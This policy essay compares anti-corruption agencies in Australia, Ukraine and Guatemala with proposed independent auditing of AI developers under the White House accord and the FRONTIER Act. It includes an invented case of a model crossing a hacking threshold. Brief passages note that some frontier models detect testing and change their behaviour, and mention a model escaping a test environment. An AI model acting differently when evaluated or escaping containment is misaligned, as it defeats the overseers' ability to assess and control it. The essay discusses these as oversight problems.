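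*AB v IBAC* arose after IBAC showed a senior official, known as AB, a draft of its criticisms, and AB wanted the evidence behind them. In March 2024, the High Court of Australia held that "adverse material" meant that evidence, so showing someone only the proposed conclusions would not be enough. But IBAC could meet its duty by disclosing the substance of the evidence, without handing over every document or transcript.

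This is a sensible compromise. Someone told only that IBAC thinks he misused confidential information can do little except deny it. If he learns that the finding rests on an email he forwarded on a particular day, he can explain why he sent it. IBAC can often avoid identifying an informant, because it can summarise the evidence.

### Public hearings in New South Wales

A right to answer a draft report comes too late for someone the agency has already questioned in public. In 2014 the New South Wales ICAC planned a public inquiry into an allegation that Margaret Cunneen, a senior prosecutor, had advised her son's girlfriend to fake chest pains to avoid a breath test after a car crash. Cunneen denied it. The allegation was already widely known when the High Court ruled in 2015 that the commission had no power to investigate it, because the alleged conduct would not have made any public official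 act dishonestly.

David Levine, the inspector who oversaw the commission, severely criticised its handling of the case and recommended that it hold all its hearings in private. An independent panel reviewing the commission's powers had reached the opposite conclusion. Its members, former Australian chief justice Murray Gleeson and barrister Bruce McClintock, thought public inquiries were important for exposing corruption. Public hearings can also prompt new witnesses to come forward and let people judge for themselves whether the questioning is fair.

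Parliament kept public hearings but changed who decides to hold them. The commission now has three commissioners, and the chief commissioner needs the agreement of at least one other to hold one. Victoria and the federal government allow public hearings only in exceptional circumstances.

Concern for people under investigation can be entirely justified and still give politicians a convenient reason to weaken a commission that investigates them. Operation Sandon, an investigation of a Melbourne council by Victoria's anti-corruption commission, IBAC, became intensely controversial after Amanda Stapledon, a former councillor, took her own life. Robert Redlich, the former head of IBAC, later alleged political interference in the commission's work and argued that it needed greater powers.

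AI auditors rarely need public hearings, because most of their evidence is technical records. They can usually criticise a company's decision without naming the engineer who carried it out. Senior executives who approved a release have a weaker claim to anonymity.

### The Robodebt referrals

In July 2023 an Australian royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful government scheme that had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The royal commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate any of them. It thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. Hundreds of people complained to the anti-corruption commission's inspector, Gail Furness.

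In October 2024 Furness found that the commissioner, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest. Brereton had declared a previous professional relationship with one of the six and left the final decision to a deputy. But he stayed in the discussions, including the meeting at which the deputy decided, and helped settle the reasons and the public statement. Furness classed this as officer misconduct, though she treated it as a mistake, not deliberate wrongdoing.

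She had no power to reverse the decision, but she recommended that an independent person reconsider it. The commission appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge. In February 2025, after his review, the commission announced that it would investigate all six referrals, which it had received 19 months earlier.

The inspector was effective because she could read the records of an internal decision and publish her conclusions without taking over the investigation. If Brereton had left the room, the commission might still have declined to investigate, but nobody could have blamed his relationship with one of the six people. If an AI auditor's director has close ties to a developer, the auditor should therefore exclude the director from the whole audit, including discussions about its wording.

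### The criticism of Ukraine's agencies

Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies survived the government's attempt to control them in July 2025, but have since faced accusations of being too powerful. On 19 August 2026 they released wiretap recordings of senior officials in the president's office. In an Economist article on the resulting crisis, an unnamed senior official described the anti-corruption bureau (NABU), the specialised prosecutor's office and the High Anti-Corruption Court as "effectively a parallel government", according to Censor.NET's English summary, *Amid intensified Russian strikes, Ukraine is drowning in corruption and political chaos*.

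Some Ukrainian coverage, such as KP.UA's *«Це політична зброя»* ("It's a political weapon"), presented the phrase as the magazine's own verdict. The magazine's article gave both sides. Supporters regard the agencies as a counterweight to a powerful president while parliament and the opposition are weak. Critics fear that the agencies decide for themselves when to destabilise the government.

The most specific complaint is that the agencies released the recordings on the day parliament voted on a new defence minister. The previous minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had called for elections the evening before. According to the article, even people close to NABU acknowledged that it was becoming more political and that no procedural reason explained the date. A former detective warned that the agencies' access to private conversations could become a political weapon. *COMMENT: Zelenskiy won the vote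 but the anti-corruption cases are closing in* (Aris, 2026) reports that the think tank publication Carnegie Politika made a similar argument on 31 August.

Oleksandr Klymenko, who heads the specialised prosecutor's office, called the claims manipulation. He said that complex operations take months and that the agencies often choose the date several weeks ahead, when they cannot know what will be happening in politics (Статус, *Керівник САП відповів на закиди іноЗМІ про «паралельні органи влади»*, 2026). NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, called the theme of politicisation "extremely dangerous" and said the law was the bureau's only red line (LB.ua, *Семен Кривонос*, 2026).

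Klymenko's answer is persuasive for searches and arrests, which need a lot of preparation. It is less persuasive for recordings, because an agency that already has them could usually publish them a day later. The record of charges against politicians offers some evidence against a partisan motive. The Kyiv Independent reports that 41 lawmakers, from both the government and the opposition, have faced corruption-related charges during this parliament, and that 21 of the current 393 are suspects or defendants. But an agency can charge people from every party and still time its announcements for political effect.

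Suspects also benefit from accusing the agencies of political motives, whether or not the accusation is true. Sukhov (2026), in *A new defense for Ukraine's corruption suspects*, reports that in November 2026 several current and former officials under investigation said the cases were meant to influence peace negotiations with Russia. An outside reviewer with access to the files could check such claims by finding out when and why the agencies chose the dates of their actions. A written rule on when the agencies may publish recordings would make this check easier.

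### Agencies and trust in the state

Even an agency that behaves properly can make people trust their government less. Gemperle argues that this happened in Nepal and Guatemala. He chose to study their agencies partly because they had very different degrees of authority.

Nepal's anti-corruption agency became active in 2001 and charged prominent officials. The media reported the cases widely, and complaints to the agency rose. After nearly seven years without a permanent head, the agency got a new chief commissioner in 2013, and complaints surged again. Gemperle interprets the rise in complaints as a sign that people had become more aware of corruption and that the state had lost legitimacy.

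His own figures suggest the opposite. Between surveys in 2008 and 2014, trust in the agency rose from 49% to 75%, trust in the central government from 45% to 61%, and trust in political parties from 27% to 40%. Trust in the police, courts and parliament rose too. More complaints could also mean that people expected the agency to act on them, as in Hong Kong.

The evidence from Guatemala is stronger. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala was set up in 2007 under an agreement between the government and the United Nations. By 2010 people trusted it significantly more than any domestic institution, but this trust did not spread to the rest of the state. In 2015 the commission and the attorney general exposed a customs fraud that involved top government officials. Weekly protests followed, the vice president resigned, and the president dropped his plan to let the commission's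 mandate expire. Jimmy Morales, a later president whom the commission had also investigated, ended its work in 2019.

Not all loss of trust is harmful. Guatemalans who learned that senior officials were stealing customs revenue had good reason to trust them less. The loss is more damaging if the agency exaggerates, or if a government blocks every remedy and people conclude that nothing can improve. Likewise, an AI auditor should not try to preserve public confidence in a developer whose safeguards do not work, but it should report whether the developer has fixed them.

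### Quality control for AI auditors

Auditors of AI developers can make the same kinds of mistakes as anti-corruption agencies, and there are far fewer established checks on them. Financial auditing also relied on self-regulation until a disaster. American accounting firms used to review one another's work, and Arthur Andersen received a favourable review from a competitor shortly after its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work.

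Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board. Its inspectors examine a sample of each firm's audits, every year at the largest firms and at least every three years at the others. In 2023 they found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. Even so, experienced firms with detailed professional standards often do inadequate work, and AI auditors have few such standards.

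A licence for AI auditors should require two kinds of competence. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. A team could combine both and state in its report who was responsible for each conclusion.

Regulators also need penalties short of withdrawing a licence. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, closing one would leave its clients without an auditor and the other two with more market power. Andersen's collapse had a similar effect on accounting, reducing the five largest firms to four. Germany's audit regulator used a milder penalty in 2023 over EY's audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported billions of nonexistent euros. The regulator fined EY and barred it for two years from taking on new listed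 companies and similar clients.

Repeat audits would show which firms deserve a penalty. There will be few audits to sample: if each of the six companies that signed the White House accord received two reports a year, checking 20% of them would mean only two or three. A better method would be to check part of every report. Suppose a report makes 50 factual claims that another team can verify, such as that the developer ran a particular test, and that five are false. If a second team checks ten claims at random, the chance that it misses all five is:

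(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 31%

The second team would therefore have a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one of the 50 claims were false, the chance would fall to 20%, so the team should always check the claims that the main conclusion depends on.

Inspecting a sample of a firm's audits works only if the firm cannot predict which ones will be chosen. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an employee of the board that oversees auditors, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board would inspect. Others at the board later leaked more, and KPMG staff improved some of the files before inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

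### Job moves and other interests

The KPMG case is one reason to restrict moves between overseers and the companies they oversee. Another is that an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be lenient towards it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

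A ban on all moves between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI institute. A narrower rule would stop auditors from reviewing their own past work. It would also require them to report any job talks with a developer immediately and to wait perhaps a year before joining a company they had audited. Junior staff might need a shorter wait or some pay during it, because otherwise few engineers would take the job.

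Auditors should also disclose other interests. Desai wants assessors to reveal relevant commercial relationships before they start work and to document how they handle conflicts. Auditors should list any shares they still hold in a developer they used to work for, any free use of a developer's models and any travel a developer pays for. The Tong affair suggests that someone outside the audit firm should check this list against the firm's accounts.

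### Accountability without control

All these checks make the overseer answer to somebody, so it is crucial who that is. An overseer is accountable if an independent reviewer can examine its conduct under known rules and publish reasons for any criticism. Furness, for example, could criticise Brereton but could not tell the commission what to conclude about the six people. An overseer is controlled if the party it watches, or someone acting for that party, can decide what it investigates or reports. Ukraine's law of July 2025 would have allowed such control by letting the prosecutor general close cases against senior officials.

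An investigation of an overseer can be an attempt to control it. On 14 September 2026, Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, announced charges against NABU's director, Kryvonos. *Disgraced top prosecutor's attack on anti-corruption bodies may trigger a political crisis* (Sukhov, 2026) calls these "revenge charges" and reports that analysts were unsure whether Kravchenko was trying to save himself or had the backing of the president's administration. The head of an agency should not be above the law, but someone with no personal stake in the agency's cases should decide whether to charge him.

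Before publication, an AI auditor should give the developer its draft criticisms and the substance of the evidence, as *AB v IBAC* required of IBAC. The criticisms should be specific enough to answer. If the auditor says the records contain results for only six of the ten promised tests, rather than that testing was "inadequate", the developer can produce the other four. The developer might have two weeks to reply, and the auditor would print the reply beside the finding. The auditor should correct any errors the developer demonstrates, but the developer should not be able to rewrite the conclusion or delay publication by answering late.

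## A design for overseeing AI safety commitments, and where the comparison fails

The table lists the main protections that anti-corruption agencies have needed, or that AI oversight seems to need. The last two columns show whether each appears in the voluntary White House accord and in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Design feature | Pressure it resists | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
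|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Companies or a president ending the scheme at will | No | Yes, an ordinary statute |
| Right to see records, staff and systems | Selective disclosure | No | Yes |
| Auditor chosen by someone other than the developer | Shopping for a lenient auditor | No | No, though the largest developers must choose a licensed one |
| Funding that nobody can quickly cut | Financial retaliation | No | No |
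| Protection for employees who speak to overseers | Fear of dismissal | No | No, only a confidential channel for reporting incidents |
| Unedited report to an outside authority | Quiet burial of a finding | No, the report goes to the board | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Duty to publish | Private deals | No | Yes, with redactions |
| Limits on rewriting commitments | Lowering a standard that a model would fail | No | Weak, the developer explains changes afterwards |
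| Fines larger than the gain from breaking a rule | Releasing early and paying the fine | No | Only for defying an emergency order |
| Power to delay a release | Competition between developers | No | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Secure tenure for the overseer's head | Dismissal over an unwelcome case | No | No |
| Outside checks on the auditor | Capture and careless work | No | Partly, through licences, repeat assessments and a yearly federal review |

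The accord contains none of the twelve, although its board committees could still act on what auditors tell them. The bill is much stronger on information and consequences than on independence. An earlier draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists whistleblower protections in its table of contents, but the FRONTIER Act has no such section.

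### A threshold crossed three weeks before launch

An invented case shows how these features work together. A developer has promised to hold back any model that can break into at least five of ten simulated company networks without help, until extra safeguards are working. In the developer's own tests, the new model broke into four. Three weeks before launch, the auditor gives the model more time and better tools, and it breaks into six. A rival has just released a model with similar abilities. The safeguards would take two months to build, and each day of delay would cost about $5.5 million in sales, or $330 million in total.

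Suppose first that the company hired the auditor, who reports to its board:

1. Day 0: The auditor tells the managers who commissioned the audit. They reply that few real attackers have such good tools and that the promise refers to the company's own tests. An auditor who wants next year's contract could agree to write that the model is "approaching" the threshold. The finding could stop here without anyone lying.
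2. Day 5: The report reaches the board committee, whose next meeting falls after the launch. The finding could stop here if the chair simply waits.
3. Day 8: The chair calls an urgent meeting. Managers argue that attackers can already use the rival's model, so a delay would cost $330 million and protect nobody. The directors could agree.
4. Day 12: If the directors hesitate, managers could propose raising the threshold to seven networks. The launch would then no longer break the promise.
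5. Day 21: The company launches the model. Its contract forbids the auditor to talk about the finding, and the accord gives nobody a duty to inform the government or the public.

The argument about the rival is partly right, because a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. But the second model could be cheaper, have weaker safeguards or reach customers whom the rival turns away. If every developer accepted the argument, a threshold would bind only the company in the lead. The board does have one advantage over any regulator, which is that its directors can stop the launch the same afternoon, without a hearing.

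Now suppose that a statutory body assigns the auditor, has a legal right of access and secure funding, and must publish what it finds:

1. Day 0: The auditor sends the result to the body and the developer at the same time. The developer cannot replace the auditor. It could have prevented the finding only by illegally hiding what the model can do.
2. Day 3: A second team repeats the tests. If it scores the model at four, the body has to report that the results conflict, and the finding might rightly stop here.
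3. Days 3 to 10: The developer sees the evidence and has a week to answer, because the usual two weeks would leave too little time before launch. It could ask a court to block publication.
4. Day 12: The body publishes the promise and the scores but not the attack methods. Ministers could press the head to wait or classify the result. They cannot easily threaten the budget, but a friendly legislature could still change the law.
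5. Day 21: The developer can still launch, because a duty to publish does not include a power to delay.

To deal with the last step, the body would need the power to hold back the release or impose a fine of more than $5.5 million a day. It could also test the rival's model, which a company's own auditor cannot do.

The finding could fail at about as many points in the second arrangement as in the first. But in the first, the developer, or someone it pays or appoints, controls every one of those points. To make the finding fail in the second, the developer would need help from a judge or a minister, or would have to break its promise in public.

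The FRONTIER Act would produce a result somewhere between the two. Suppose the auditor is a licensed assessor who approved the developer's safeguards at the last review. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the assessor would have seven days to report that the approval no longer held. The developer would then have seven days to describe its response, and the assessor another seven to comment. If both took the full time, the comment would arrive on launch day, and the government might not receive it until a week later. The bill's publication rule covers regular assessment reports but not these extra ones, and people could not obtain them through a freedom of information request. The developer could also raise its threshold the day before launch and justify the change 30 days later.

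One provision would help by requiring the developer to publish the results of its own risk assessments by launch day and barring it from knowingly misleading readers about them. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power might not apply, because breaking into six simulated networks may not count as an imminent catastrophe. The sponsors could fix much of this by requiring developers to publish the extra reports and to announce any weakening of a commitment before it takes effect.

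### Vague promises

Bribery suspects are judged against a law they did not write, but an AI developer writes its own safety commitments, often loosely, and can change them at short notice. An auditor may therefore have no firm standard for judging the developer's conduct.

Anti-corruption law had to solve a similar problem. Hong Kong's unexplained-wealth offence lets investigators compare what an official earned with what he owned, without proving a particular bribe. AI developers could make their safety commitments just as easy to check. Anyone with the records can audit a promise to run 40 named tests and hold back a model that passes 20 of them, which is not true of a promise to "take appropriate precautions".

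The FRONTIER Act would implement part of this design by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes the flexibility of leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. However, strictly enforcing promises that developers write themselves could lead them to promise less, so the minimum requirements would have to be demanding.

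This objection mainly affects the rule on rewriting commitments. The overseer should keep a dated copy of each framework and judge a model by the version in force when testing began. A developer could strengthen a commitment at any time, but might have to give 90 days' public notice before weakening one. If a commitment turned out to be a mistake, the overseer could approve a faster change and publish the reason.

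### Uncertain predictions

An anti-corruption agency usually investigates whether someone took money, while an AI overseer may have to judge whether a model will cause harm. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark's scale, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

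Chance alone can change the outcome of a small test. Suppose the model in the invented case really succeeds in 60% of independent attempts, which is over the 50% threshold. In ten attempts, it would still succeed fewer than five times about 17% of the time. In 40 attempts, it would succeed fewer than 20 times only about 7% of the time. A developer that wants to pass therefore has a reason to run few attempts, so a good commitment should state how many the developer will run. Brundage and colleagues also want to let auditors define their own measures, not just confirm results from tests that the company selected.

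Part of an auditor's work avoids the problem, because checking whether the developer ran a promised test only involves the past. The rest depends on uncertain forecasts, but regulators in other fields already act on those. Officials approve a new drug after limited trials and then watch for side effects that the trials were too short or too small to reveal. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, see this as a precedent for AI. But they also cite research that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release.

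The duty to publish should therefore require reports to separate what the developer did, what the tests measured and with what margin of error, and what the auditor concludes about the risk. Nguyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should certify a developer's processes and monitoring instead of single results, and should acknowledge that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

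The FRONTIER Act would also revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a good reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful.

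### When the overseer understands less

An ICAC investigator can understand a bank statement as well as the suspect can, but an AI auditor may know less about a model than the developer's engineers, who do not fully understand it themselves.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and argues that this gap affects what disclosure can achieve. One of the simplest systems it covers is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts little better than untrained volunteers, and the main obstacle to checking it is a trade secret that the authorities could order the company to reveal. The FDA can still assess most of the more than 1,250 AI medical devices it has authorised, because they do narrow jobs. Some frontier models, however, can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour,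 so even full access to a model's weights and training logs may not show how it will behave in use.

Rost rated the six arrangements on six qualities. Two were under strain in most cases: whether the public gets acceptable reasons for decisions, and whether the people affected can contest those decisions. The ability to correct or stop a system depended more on how well designed the institution was. These ratings are one person's judgement. The most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions, so it is unclear from the study whether capability or weak institutions caused the strain.

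Still, it suggests that overseers should rely more on powers that do not require them to understand a model completely. A regulator can order a developer to disconnect its tests from the internet without knowing why a model escaped from one. The burden of proof could also shift to the developer. If a developer cannot explain to a competent outsider why a model is safe enough to release, the overseer should treat its safety as unproven.

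The shortage of experts is easier to fix than our limited understanding of models. Nguyen and colleagues propose creating stable careers for evaluators, offering scholarships in return for public service, and having companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools. Those engineers should not help evaluate their own employers.

Overseers will also use AI to keep up. METR used Anthropic's models to analyse data about Anthropic. Rost thinks disclosure does little to help once the system under oversight has become part of the process. A model might, for example, miss a flaw that it shares with its successor. The right of access should therefore let auditors use other developers' models as well. To avoid sending one company's secrets to another, they could run a model with downloadable weights on the audited company's premises.

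### A handful of firms

A civil service has thousands of offices, and an agency can deter most officials by catching some of them. AI oversight involves only a few companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who presents the small number as an advantage because the bill can leave startups alone.

Having few developers to oversee also has advantages. An overseer can examine all of them instead of choosing some by lottery, and it can compare their practices. If five companies keep their test records for years and one deletes them after a month, the overseer knows to ask that company why.

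But each company also matters more to the overseer than any one officer did to the ICAC. The ICAC could lose a case against a police sergeant and carry on as before, whereas an overseer that falls out with one of six developers can no longer work well with a sixth of the companies it oversees. A decision against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will also draw ministers' attention.

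With so few developers and audit firms, random assignment would soon pair the same ones again. A public body with permanent staff could instead move its team leaders to a different developer every three years or so, to reduce the risk of capture. A second team that had never worked with the developer could review the most important conclusions before publication.

### Governments that want AI to succeed

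The most serious weakness in the comparison is probably that an overseer's independence from the developer is of little use if the government wants the same thing as the developer. A minister who protects someone taking bribes has to hide it, but one who wants an AI system released early can openly defend that as good for medicine, growth or national defence, and may be right.

The signing of the accord showed how close the government and AI developers can be. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day of the signing, he also launched an AI-powered website for federal services, so his government is a customer as well as an overseer. Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for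 taking responsibility for safety.

But governments also want banks and airlines to succeed, and they still regulate them, partly because a disaster would hurt the whole industry. Singapore's leaders had a similar reason to suppress bribery. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the commercial version of this argument at the signing, saying that companies earn trust through safety. The argument is good for harms that customers notice quickly, but weaker for a rare catastrophe that might happen under a later government, because today's leaders benefit from speed and may never face the consequences.

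The design question here is who controls the overseer. The United States faced this question with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license assessors, although the department's job includes promoting American business.

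The bill would also concentrate power. The Commerce Secretary's emergency order would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. This would prevent improvised bans on companies the president dislikes, but if the Secretary did nothing, no other federal official could intervene on those grounds. States could not set their own audit, risk disclosure or incident reporting rules for developers, although they could still enforce general laws such as consumer protection. A separate safety agency that reported to Congress would be harder for one friendly administration to neutralise, especially if states kept some power to act.

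### Cases that last longer than models

The case against Donald Tsang, Hong Kong's former leader, took seven years, and a frontier model may be obsolete within one. Even METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report appeared only in May. The FRONTIER Act could also be slow to start, and two years could easily pass between its enactment and the first report. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers would not need an assessor until a year after the first suitable one got its licence, and the first report might take another six months.

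Investigators can act much faster than courts, though. The ICAC can ask a judge to freeze a suspect's assets or take his passport long before a trial. A company also lasts longer than its models, and one that skipped a promised test for the last model may well skip it for the next. A late finding can still justify closer supervision and a fine.

Speed mainly affects the power to delay. An overseer could be allowed to delay a release for, say, 14 days while it repeated a test. The delay would end automatically unless the overseer published reasons to continue it. The overseer would also need to know about models before they approach release. The FRONTIER Act would help with this, because large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

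### Banks, nuclear plants and aircraft

For routine oversight, bank supervision is probably a better model than an anti-corruption agency. Large banks are few, complicated and quick to change, and their supervisors do not usually suspect a crime. Supervisors first examine how a bank manages its risks, then look at the underlying data if something seems wrong. Financial firms must also keep business conversations on channels that officials can later inspect. A similar rule for decisions about releasing a model would make it harder to hide why a manager overruled a safety team.

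Bank supervisors can use agreed measures such as value at risk, a statistical estimate of how much a bank could lose in a given period. AI supervisors have no equivalent, so they would have to use more discretion, which would make capture more dangerous. Much of what bank supervisors find also stays confidential. An AI supervisor would therefore still need the independent appointments and public reporting that anti-corruption agencies depend on.

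Nuclear regulation is a better model than anti-corruption agencies for overseeing dangerous experiments. An operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor, because a fine after an accident would be too late. AI models change far more often than reactors, so licensing every version of every model would be very slow. But a government could license the facilities where developers test a model's ability to hack, and check that they are isolated from the internet before any test begins. Such a rule might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

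Williams and Scurrell point out that aircraft manufacturers cannot simply vouch for their own planes, which need independent certification and further checks throughout their working lives. But the American regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators delegate this work partly because manufacturers have more of the experts, and AI regulators will be tempted to do the same.

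Aviation also separates accident investigation from regulation and punishment. The US National Transportation Safety Board studies crashes and publishes its conclusions, but it cannot fine anyone, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Engineers at OpenAI might have spoken more freely about that break-in to a similar body than to California's attorney general, who was preparing to sue. The attorney general could still have built his own case. An AI accident board would need secure funding and tenure as much as any anti-corruption agency, because its reports could embarrass the regulator that had approved the developer's safeguards.
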